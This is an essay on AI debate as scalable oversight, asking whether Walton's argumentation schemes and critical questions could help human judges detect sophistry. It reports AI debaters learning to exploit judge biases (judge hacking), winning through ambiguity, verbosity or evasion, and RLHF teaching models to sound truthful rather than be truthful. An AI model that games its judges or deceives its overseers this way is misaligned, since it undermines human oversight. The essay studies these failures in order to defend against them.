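# Can Critical Questions from Argumentation Theory Help Human Judges Detect Sophistry in AI Debate?

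## AI debate, its human judges, and what counts as detecting sophistry

AI debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot fully check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person who knows less about the question than either system, decides which answer to accept. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method.

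People supervise AI mostly by judging what it produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement also enters at other stages, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. All of this works only while people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of computer code, where a person reading a program may be unable to tell whether it will run. According to *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), AI systems were surpassing human performance in competition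 mathematics and coding by 2026.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This can happen without anyone intending it. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

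### From question to verdict

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains exactly what the other loses.

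Their example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, and the debaters do not need to list everything relevant to the choice. A debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because either of them would have taken a better line if there were one.

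An example from arithmetic shows how far debate could extend what a judge can check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, a count too long for the judge to check. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty halvings a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved a general result: with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Quick checks here are those whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems whose answers such a judge could verify directly. Irving and colleagues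 offer the proof as an analogy. The judge in the proof never misreads the last step, and for human judges the proposal rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In Michael and colleagues' experiments with people, two debaters have read a science fiction story that the judge has not. The judge first gives a probability for each of two answers to a question about the story. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters take turns. Each debater's turn is limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations that the software marks as verbatim. The judge can ask questions, revises the probabilities each round, and decides when to stop. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stops immediately with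 80% on the right answer scores −0.32, one at 50% scores −1, and one at 20% scores −2.32, so a judge loses more by being confident in the wrong answer than by admitting doubt.

Other researchers do not let judges interact with the debaters. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave each participant a finished debate of six speeches about a detective story, three for each side, and asked which suspect was guilty. Participants had no way to ask the debaters any questions they thought of.

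### The verdict as a training signal

A debate can help someone answer a question, but the original proposal also used the verdicts to train the debaters. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman gives an example in which the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, so the debater for A receives a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Over many debates, training reinforces whatever persuades the judges. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates.

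An AI model can also replace the human judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They sampled the judge eight times for each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remainder, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also study debate mainly as a way of assigning rewards to answers.

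In that formula, truth affects the reward only through the judge's decision. A debater that wins because the judge made a mistake gets the same reward as one that wins by being right, and if the mistake is systematic, training will teach debaters to exploit it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this failure by its established name, judge hacking. Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. It could give better answers than judges would reach alone if they drop a bias once somebody points it out, but worse answers if they welcome whatever confirms their bias. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates these outcomes, and say that nobody knows which side of it people are on. Anything that made people better judges with little effort would therefore be valuable.

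### Consultancy

Researchers measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They gave it twice a debater's allowance of text and quotations, so that a judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, since an ordinary chatbot may be right more than half the time and is not instructed to defend false answers.

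*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary use of AI, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In both cases, there is no opponent with a reason to expose flaws in the answer. A list of questions might therefore help more in consultancy than in debate, where a competent opponent may already have raised the right objection.

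### Four forms of sophistry

Sophistry here means argument that persuades more than its support warrants. The definition does not require intent, because a debater can learn the habit in training without planning to deceive. It covers four kinds of fault, which a single speech may combine. Suppose a debater credits a town's new speed cameras with a fall in road deaths.

The reasoning may be invalid, as when a debater argues that the cameras caused a fall in deaths because deaths fell after the cameras arrived. Liu and colleagues put seven such fallacies into their debates, including hasty generalisation, the straw man (attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim) and the false dilemma (pretending that only two options exist). A careful reader needs no outside knowledge to find such flaws.

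Ambiguous wording is harder to identify. A debater might use "accidents" to mean fatal crashes when citing the figures and all collisions when drawing the conclusion. Each sentence is defensible under some reading, but the argument works only because the meaning changes midway. According to AISI, earlier studies at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win this way.

Selective evidence can consist entirely of true statements. For example, a debater might report three junctions where deaths fell and leave out nine where they did not. Debate formats make this easier because they limit what the judge sees. Under the limits that Michael and colleagues set, the two sides together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Nothing in the debater's text shows the omission, so the judge has to suspect it or the opponent has to supply what is missing.

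Persuasive presentation adds no support to an argument. The debater makes the same case at twice the length, or in the vocabulary of traffic engineering, or opens with a striking figure that influences how the judge sees everything after it. Liu and colleagues describe the corresponding weaknesses in judges as verbosity bias, pro-jargon bias and anchoring. AI judges have them too. Kenton and colleagues capped the length of critiques after critics began winning almost every exchange by writing more. But sound arguments can also be long or technical, so a judge who marks down every long speech will reject some of them.

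An unsound argument can also support a true conclusion. The cameras may have saved lives even if the argument for them is bad. Liu and colleagues built this into their experiment by giving the manipulative style sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. A judge who spots the manipulation and votes against the side using it will therefore sometimes vote against the truth. Detecting sophistry is thus different from choosing the right answer, and an experiment can measure either one.

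### Better judgement or more suspicion

Argumentation theorists have sorted everyday arguments into common types and listed critical questions for each type. Each question is about one way that arguments of that type can fail. For an argument that relies on an expert's opinion, one critical question is whether the person is an expert in the field the claim belongs to.

A judge who uses critical questions will probably reject more bad arguments, but so would a judge who rejects every argument. Detecting sophistry requires discrimination, the ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. General distrust is a shift towards rejecting arguments whether or not they are sound. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) gives an example from research on misinformation: a lesson that makes people doubt all news will weaken both the false belief that 5G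 towers cause COVID-19 and the true belief that vaccination protects against serious illness.

Suppose a reader sees 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments and accepts 80 of the sound ones and 60 of the unsound ones. The reader has judged 120 of the 200 correctly (80 sound and 40 unsound), or 60%. The table compares this result with the same reader's results after either of two imaginary courses, one teaching suspicion and the other teaching reasoning.

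| | Sound accepted (of 100) | Unsound accepted (of 100) | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 80 | 60 | 60% | 0.59 |
| After the suspicion course | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 |
| After the reasoning course | 80 | 30 | 75% | 1.37 |

After the suspicion course, the reader accepted a third fewer bad arguments but made as many mistakes as before, because they also rejected more sound ones. Counting only the bad arguments accepted would make the course look like a success. After the reasoning course, the reader accepted half as many bad arguments as before and rejected no more sound ones.

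The last column gives the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend that theory for any area of psychology in which people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. The calculation needs two proportions, the hit rate *H* (sound arguments accepted) and the false-alarm rate *F* (unsound arguments accepted). Notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula:

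d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Before any course, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.59. After the reasoning course, z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), which is 1.37 using unrounded values. A d′ of 0 means the reader accepts both kinds of argument equally often.

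The formula assumes that every argument gives the reader some impression of its strength, that sound arguments give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader accepts any argument that passes a personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of sound and unsound arguments. Distrust raises the threshold without changing this distance. If the suspicion course had done only that, a reader who now accepts 60 sound arguments would accept about 37 unsound ones. The reader in the table accepts 40, so d′ falls from 0.59 to 0.51 even though the percentage correct stays the same. Where people give ratings instead of accepting or rejecting, Seabrooke and colleagues plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each point of the rating scale and measure the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

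Distrust lowers accuracy more when most arguments are sound. With 900 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones, the same acceptance rates make 76% of judgments correct before any course, 60% after the suspicion course and 79% after the reasoning course.

In a debate with two possible answers, a judge who distrusts both sides equally must still choose one, and ends up close to guessing. Distrust therefore shows up mainly as lower confidence. In consultancy, where the judge is offered only one answer, distrust shows up directly as a greater readiness to reject it. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests having judges rate each claim in a debate as true or false and computing d′ from their ratings, which would provide more information than the final verdict.

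### Three conditions

Critical questions would help debate judges only if judges could apply them, doing so made judges better at telling sophistry from sound argument, and the improvement lasted once debaters adapted.

To apply a critical question, the judge has to recognise what type of argument a debater is making, pick a question that matters, and decide whether the debate contains a satisfactory answer. The judge has to do this with little reading time and on an unfamiliar subject. Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and this also applies when a critical question exposes the flaw.

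Careful questioning does not automatically make judges better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Any argument short enough for a debate, even a sound one, leaves some critical questions unanswered. A judge who treats every open question as a refutation has in effect become more suspicious of all arguments. The questions help only if unsound arguments fail them more often or more seriously than sound ones do, and if the judge can see the difference.

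Adaptation is the hardest of the three to test. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters, even if more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Training debaters against judges who use a known list of questions would reward any reply that satisfies the judges, true or not, and would push debaters towards faults the list does not cover. Bowman raises a related doubt in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that people may keep misjudging some kinds of argument however often they are warned about the fallacy. A convincing test would need debaters who have practised against judges using the questions and had a reason to beat them.

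## How critical questions test an argument

Most everyday arguments can fail even when everything the speaker has said is true. If a doctor tells a patient that a rash is measles, the patient has good reason to believe it, although doctors sometimes misdiagnose. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can remove its support for the conclusion. Anyone who refused to rely on it would have to ignore doctors, witnesses and weather forecasts. Critical questions help a listener decide whether a usually reliable type of argument has gone wrong in a particular case.

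### Schemes and their questions

Arthur Hastings paired types of argument with critical questions in his doctoral dissertation in the early 1960s. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, took up the idea in his 1996 book *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning*, which describes about thirty schemes and gives each its own questions.

One scheme is argument from sign, which Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, illustrates with examples from Walton's book. Someone sees bear tracks in the snow and concludes that a bear has passed, or sees Bob biting his nails and concludes that he is worried. Walton took two questions for this scheme from Hastings: how strongly the sign goes with the thing it is a sign of, and whether anything else would explain the sign better. The bear-track argument holds up well under both questions, because it takes a bear's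 paw to make the tracks. The nail-biting argument has the same form, but the questions show that it is weaker, because people also bite their nails from habit or boredom.

In 2008 Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published a fuller catalogue, *Argumentation Schemes*. Theorists often use its scheme for argument from expert opinion as their example. Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, sets it out with two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

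- E is an expert in the field to which claim A belongs.
- E says that A is true.
- Therefore, A is true.

The scheme has six critical questions. The last column of the table draws on the explanation in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007).

| Question | What the listener asks | What a bad answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | E's word carries little weight |
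| Field | Does E's expertise cover the subject of A? | E has no qualifications, or has them in something else |
| Opinion | What did E say that implies A? | The speaker has misreported or stretched E's words |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | There is reason to doubt E despite the expertise |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree about A? | E may be mistaken, and the other experts may support the opposite conclusion |
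| Backup evidence | Does E have evidence for A? | E is only giving an opinion |

Godden and Walton connect critical questions to a test that applies to any argument. The premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. Each critical question applies part of that test at a point where one type of argument commonly fails. When an argument relies on an expert, asking whether other experts agree is a more definite task than asking only whether the premises are sufficient, which leaves the listener to work out what might be wrong with relying on that expert.

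An argument from example supports a general claim with a case. Becker reports in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions* that the first question in the 2008 catalogue is whether the speaker has described the case truthfully. A careful listener would also ask whether the case is typical and whether something unusual about it explains the result.

In an argument from consequences, a speaker supports an action because its results would be good, or opposes it because they would be bad. In practical reasoning, which is closely related, the speaker starts from a goal and picks a way to reach it. Godden and Walton give five questions for practical reasoning. Are there other ways to reach the goal? Is the proposed way acceptable, or the best one? Is it possible? Does it have bad side effects? Does the goal conflict with other goals? Most of these are just as useful against an argument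 from consequences, since a speaker can easily list the benefits of a policy and leave out its drawbacks.

### Fallacies as shortcuts

People rely on experts every day and are usually right to, even though logic textbooks have long listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Several other supposed fallacies are also usually reasonable arguments. A theory of fallacies therefore has to explain why the bad cases look so much like the good ones. Walton adopts Hans Hansen's description of a fallacy as an argument that seems to be a better argument of its kind than it is.

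Walton argues that people take a shortcut. The rule of thumb "if an expert says so, believe it" leads directly from "E is an expert" and "E says A" to "A is true". He calls this shortened argument a parascheme. The full scheme also contains the general rule that experts are usually right and several unstated conditions, such as that the expert has evidence and is speaking about their own field. Even if both stated premises are true, the argument is fallacious when somebody has skipped a condition that matters.

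One of Walton's examples is a film star who recommends a cream for acne. She may sincerely believe that the cream cured her, but she has no medical expertise. If an advertisement presents her as some sort of expert, a viewer in a hurry may accept her word without noticing that her expertise is in the wrong field. The field question prompts the viewer to check whether she is an expert in medicine.

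Arguments from lack of evidence work in a similar way. The shortcut goes from "nobody has shown that this is true" to "this is false". The full scheme adds the premise that somebody would know if the claim were true. Historians have no record of Roman soldiers receiving medals after death. If they have searched the surviving records thoroughly, they can reasonably conclude that it didn't happen. Two critical questions are how thorough the search has been and how thorough it needs to be. Even a thorough search can mislead, as when British security checks failed to expose the spy Kim Philby. Walton suggests that the fallacy of false cause has the same structure, with a jump from "X and Y go together" to "X causes Y".

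This account is the main theoretical reason to expect critical questions to expose sophistry. If a bad argument persuades because listeners skip certain conditions, and critical questions cover those conditions, then asking them should reveal what the listeners skipped. Walton offers the account as a hypothesis and supports it with worked examples rather than experiments. He applies it in detail only to expert opinion, and more briefly to lack of evidence and appeals to fear. He matches twelve traditional fallacies to schemes, but finds that others, including equivocation and begging the question, do not seem to fit any scheme.

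The account also doesn't justify rejecting every argument that takes a shortcut. Walton borrows a medical example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, in which a hospital doctor has to decide quickly whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the risk is high. If not, and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For older patients, the doctor also checks for a heart rate above 100. This procedure ignores nearly all other information, yet it classified patients more accurately than some much more complicated statistical methods. Similarly, a judge who notices that a debater has left out several conditions has reason to ask about them, but still has to find out whether any of them fails.

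Walton considers it more serious when a speaker tries to stop critical questions from being asked. Suppose someone cites a medical expert, a listener asks about the evidence, and the speaker replies, "Are you a doctor?" Even if the listener knows nothing about medicine, the reply is fallacious because it treats the expert's word as beyond question. AI debaters could use this tactic in most debates, because they normally know more than the judge. A judge who treated such a reply as a failure to answer would be applying Walton's theory correctly.

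### Who has to prove what

Someone who makes a claim normally takes on a burden of proof, an obligation to support the claim or give it up. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, so anyone who disagrees must now say why. On the older view, which Walton held in 1996, asking a suitable critical question is enough to return the burden to the speaker, and the argument fails until the speaker answers.

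Walton and Godden (2005) revise that view in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, building on Walton's work with Reed and Henry Prakken. Some questions challenge an assumption the speaker already relies on. Anyone who cites an expert assumes that the expert has evidence, so a listener can ask about the evidence without giving a reason, and the speaker has to reply. Other questions contain an allegation. Suggesting that the expert is dishonest is a new claim, which the questioner needs to support. Without this distinction, anybody could suspend any appeal to an expert just by asking whether the expert was lying.

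When a speaker cites an expert, Walton puts the burden of proof on the speaker for questions about expertise, field, opinion and backup evidence. The asker has the burden for questions about trustworthiness and consistency, and must offer some evidence that the expert is biased or dishonest, or some account of what disagreeing experts have said.

The same question can also be a request for information or an objection, depending on how someone asks it. If a listener asks whether there are other ways to reach a goal, the speaker can reply, "None that I can think of. Can you?" According to Walton and Godden, this answer restores the presumption, and the listener now has to name an alternative. Robert Pinto, another argumentation theorist, concluded that critical questions show a critic where to look for counter-evidence but have no force of their own. Godden and Walton agree that this is often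 their function, but maintain that a question can sometimes defeat an argument by itself, for example when the speaker thinks it over and realises they had overlooked several options.

These rules help a judge avoid rejecting arguments out of general distrust. A judge may wonder whether an expert is biased, but the suspicion should not count against the argument if nothing in the debate suggests bias. By contrast, if someone challenges an assumption and the debater fails to defend it, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Judges who followed these rules would reject fewer sound arguments than judges who counted every unanswered question as a defeat.

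The rules also help a fluent debater, who can answer many questions with a short, plausible reply and leave the asker to show what is wrong with it. A judge who knows little about the subject often cannot do this. In a debate, the opponent has the knowledge and the incentive to do it. In consultancy nobody has both, so the judge needs a list of questions more but is less able to follow them up.

The judge of an AI debate, much like a juror, can also find an argument too weak even if the opponent has not challenged it. Godden and Walton note that in some kinds of discussion, people who raise no objection to an argument must accept its conclusion. Jurors may not ignore the facts in evidence, but they can decline to draw the conclusion a lawyer has argued for, even if the other side never challenged the argument.

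### A debate speech, question by question

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a town should put speed cameras on all its main roads. The debater in favour makes this invented speech:

> Cameras save lives. Professor Marsh, who has studied road safety for twenty years, found that they cut deaths by a third. On Mill Road, four people died in the year before the camera arrived and one in the year after. The town wants fewer deaths, so it should put cameras on all its main roads.

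The judge first identifies the schemes of the three arguments: argument from expert opinion (Marsh), argument from example (Mill Road), and practical reasoning from the town's goal to the proposal.

Next, the judge fills in the speech's unstated assumptions. The argument about Marsh assumes that her finding applies to roads like this town's. The argument about Mill Road assumes that the camera caused the fall in deaths and that other roads would respond in the same way. The recommendation assumes that no other measure would do more good for the same money.

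The judge then asks the two debaters the six questions about Marsh. The table shows what the judge learns and how to assess it.

| Question | What the debaters say | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Marsh holds a university chair and publishes regularly | Satisfactory |
| Field | Her research is about speed and road deaths | Satisfactory |
| Opinion | The debater quotes her report, which gives the figure only for high-risk sites | The speech left out an important limit |
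| Trustworthiness | The opponent suggests that a camera company may have paid her, but offers no evidence | Disregard |
| Consistency | The opponent quotes a similar study that found a fall of a tenth | The size of the effect is uncertain |
| Backup evidence | Marsh compared 60 sites that had cameras with similar sites that did not | Satisfactory |

The argument still holds in a weaker form. There is good evidence that cameras reduce deaths at dangerous sites, perhaps by a tenth to a third. Marsh's finding gives much less support to the claim that cameras would reduce deaths on every main road.

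The figures for Mill Road turn out to be correct. The judge asks why the town chose that road for a camera, and the debater answers that the road had just had an unusually bad year. So few people die on any one road that the number varies a lot by chance, and a better year usually follows an exceptionally bad one, with or without a camera. The example therefore adds almost no support for the debater's claim. A judge who had classified this as an argument from sign would have reached the same point through Hastings's question about other explanations.

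The judge then asks about alternatives to the recommendation and its side effects. The debater knows of no better alternative, but the opponent names one, redesigning the worst junctions, and cites its cost and results. This meets the opponent's burden of proof, so the debater now has to compare the two measures. Neither side can name a serious side effect, so that question doesn't weaken the recommendation.

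The speech still gives the judge a reason to put cameras on the most dangerous roads, unless redesigning the junctions would work better. Walton and Godden use the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between an undercutter, which breaks the link between premises and conclusion, and a rebuttal, which supports the opposite conclusion. The discovery about Mill Road is an undercutter, because it does not show that cameras on all main roads would be a mistake. To decide the debate, the judge still has to ask the same questions about the opponent's case and weigh it against what is left of this speech.

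The remaining argument has to be stronger when more is at stake. Becker illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which Petersen is a Swede, hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and so Petersen is presumably not Roman Catholic. Becker observes that this argument is good enough for choosing a topic of small talk but not for issuing a passport. Likewise, the evidence about cameras might justify a trial on two roads but not the cost of covering the whole town.

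The procedure depended on help from both debaters. The debater supplied Marsh's exact words when the judge asked for them, and the opponent found the other study. If the debater had made up the details of Marsh's method, the judge would still have marked the backup evidence question as satisfactory unless the opponent objected. People who only read a finished debate, as the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment did, could have noticed that the quotation was missing, but they could not have asked for it or known whether it mattered. The judge also had to find three arguments in four sentences, and experiments would have to test whether people can learn to do that reliably.

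### Incomplete lists and where to stop

A judge could ask all six questions about Marsh and still miss a flaw in the argument. For example, if drivers avoided the roads with cameras, some of the deaths may have moved to other roads. An appeal to an expert can have this flaw, but none of the six questions covers it.

Godden and Walton accept that the lists are incomplete because they cover only typical failures. An arguer must be able to answer any critical question that somebody asks, but answering every question on the list does not guarantee a good argument. Blair is more optimistic. He holds that if the answers rule out every condition that could defeat the argument, no reason remains to deny the conclusion. That would be true of a complete list, but Godden and Walton's caution is safer for the lists that exist, especially when a debater has a reason to look for faults that the lists omit.

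Other theorists have tried to build a complete list of questions from the structure that all arguments share: a premise, a conclusion, and a step from one to the other. The judge first asks whether the premise is correct. The judge then asks about the step, for example what general connection it relies on and whether the present case is an exception. Finally, the judge asks whether there is further evidence or any argument against the conclusion. Each answer either ends the evaluation or leads to the next question.

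The general list covers every part of an argument but gives less guidance. Asking whether Mill Road is an exception helps only a judge who already suspects that an unusually bad year could explain the figures. The list is also strict, because an argument fails if the judge gets no clear answer about whether its premise is correct. A short debate cannot give clear answers about everything, so judges who applied this rule to every premise would reject many sound arguments.

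Even with a complete list of critical questions, a judge would not know when to stop, because every answer can be questioned in turn. If Marsh compared 60 sites, the next question is how she chose them. Walton and Godden reply that a line of questioning ends when one side cannot meet its burden of proof, either because the debater has no answer or because the asker cannot show what is wrong with the answer. Any conclusion remains provisional until the whole discussion closes. Debate formats close it by limiting the number of turns or letting the judge decide when to end it. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, each extra round reduced the judge's score by 0.05 points, so another question was worth asking only if the answer was likely to improve the judge's probabilities enough to outweigh that deduction.

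Another problem is that four of the six questions about experts call for a yes or a no. Marsh would have had evidence whether she had studied 60 sites or 3, but her finding deserves much more confidence with 60. Some theorists therefore recommend open questions, each tied to one premise, so that the answers show how strong the argument is. A judge could ask how much evidence Marsh has and how closely her sites resemble the town's main roads. Open questions would suit a judge who has to state a probability, but they require more judgement and give a persuasive debater more room to influence the rating.

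### Where the lists come from

Blair complains that Walton's 1996 book presents the questions without explaining why they are the right ones or how to tell whether a list is complete. Walton himself was not satisfied with the book's schemes. In *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, Walton and Reed (2002) call his formulation of them "rough and ready".

Blair's proposed answer is that the right questions are about the circumstances that tend to defeat arguments of a given type, because people who use a defeasible argument want to know how likely it is to fail in their case. This explains why someone should ask whether an expert has evidence but need not ask about the expert's shoe size. It does not show that the six questions in the catalogue cover the most common or most damaging failures. To establish that, researchers would have to collect many arguments that rely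 on expert opinion and record how each one failed.

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, rejects more of the theory. He asks whether Walton's approach helps people to reach justified beliefs and communicate them, and concludes that it is neither effective nor really justified. Among other features, he examines Walton's method of collecting similar arguments and abstracting their common pattern. One worry about this method is that a common way of arguing may still be a bad one.

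Blair had already recognised that each scheme needs its own justification, and he sketched two. In the first, expert opinion deserves some trust because experts have knowledge, and nobody can know something false. In the second, certain arguments from analogy rest on fairness, as when a driver stopped for speeding protests that the police let faster drivers go. These sketches make it plausible that some schemes are reasonable, but a judge cannot assume that every scheme in a catalogue is.

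Goddu (2021), in *A Simple Theory of Argument Schemes*, doubts that schemes are a fundamental part of any theory of argument. He takes the argument that Harry hates Billy and so cannot evaluate Billy's work impartially. He replaces one part of it at a time with a variable and produces fifteen patterns. At the most general level, every argument has the form "X, so Y". If one argument fits many schemes, it has no single correct classification. This matters to a judge only when different classifications lead to different questions. The Mill Road argument could count as an argument from example or from sign, and either way the judge would look for another explanation of the fall in deaths.

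Goddu also argues that critical questions are only specific versions of the general tests that apply to any argument. Godden and Walton agree that the questions come from these tests, but defend them as reminders of where a particular type of argument is likely to fail. Goddu accepts that such reminders can be useful. Hernández (2023) goes further in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, arguing that linking the questions to schemes has harmed research. Ian Dove and Michael Nussbaum, whose work Goddu discusses, have proposed questions that do not depend on schemes, partly because students find schemes hard to recognise.

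Becker thinks that a critic could, in principle, write out all the unstated premises of an argument and would then only have to check them. Nobody has time for that during a debate, so it helps to have memorised the premises that speakers usually leave out, in the form of questions. He thinks the number of schemes should depend on who has to remember them, with more for experts than for school students, but he considers sixty too many and three too few. With a shorter list, a judge has less to memorise but must work out more of what could be wrong with each argument.

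## Which misleading tactics critical questions can reach in a debate

The case for AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues (2018) that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will push both debaters towards honesty. Judges might then have little use for a list of critical questions, because the opponent would do the questioning.

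### What the claim assumes about judges

A refutation wins a debate only if the judge recognises it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats a game of Go as a debate in which each move is an argument for the player's strategy. The rules of Go determine the winner, so persuasion can't change the result. In debates without such rules, the judge may choose a compelling lie over the correct answer.

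Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They also asked whether judges could follow the last step of a difficult debate. In their example, two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute until Alice accepts three statements about "functors" and denies a fourth that follows from them. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

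Judges must also accept that one refuted step can defeat an argument, even if they found another of the debater's points moving. This rule suits a proof, but not a case built from several pieces of weak evidence, where losing one piece may hardly matter. Most arguments that have critical questions are of the second kind. For cases built from weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

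In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell responded to these worries by proposing experiments to test how well untrained people judge debates, whether skill in judging one subject carries over to another, and whether practice or formal training helps. They were encouraged by forecasting, where a brief course in probability still improved people's predictions one or two years later. A course in critical questions could reasonably be tested in the same way.

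### What a judge can add to a good opponent

The opponent already has every reason to ask critical questions, and usually knows far more about the subject than the judge. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Basic amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie, and it depends on people thinking of the right questions. Debate can work even when finding the right question takes superhuman ability, because the opponent looks for it. Giving the judge a list of critical questions relies on a person to find the right one, as amplification does.

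A list of critical questions therefore helps only if the opponent misses a question or the judge cannot tell a good answer from an evasion. In 100 imaginary debates where one side's argument has a fatal flaw, the opponent might raise the flaw in 95, and the judge might accept an evasive reply in 20 of those. Supplying missed questions could then correct the verdict in at most five debates, while helping the judge recognise evasions could correct it in up to 20. As opponents get better at raising flaws, the list's value depends more on how well it helps the judge assess answers.

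Evasion was a serious problem in the debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019 and describe in *Writeup*. People argued about short but confusing physics problems, and one debater always defended a wrong answer. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. When asked whether a result would still hold if an iceberg's density varied, one debater asked what that meant and then put a new question to the opponent. Judges struggled to remember which objections the debaters had dealt with. The debates did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

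A judge could write down each critical question and what an answer would have to contain, then check the reply against that list. This could help the judge notice missing answers, though false ones are harder to notice. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for testing the moral reasoning of AI models, in which the evaluator poses the critical questions that match a model's argument and scores the replies, instead of scoring the argument alone.

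A judge can misunderstand a debate without either debater noticing. Irving and Askell held an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question under debate. The honest debater didn't know about the confusion, so never corrected it. In their next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. The confused judge had needed a chance to say "I don't follow", which is not a critical question in Walton's sense.

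AISI lists several of these as open research questions: whether letting people query a strong model helps them tell if its answers are accurate, which queries work best, and whether people choose the most informative ones.

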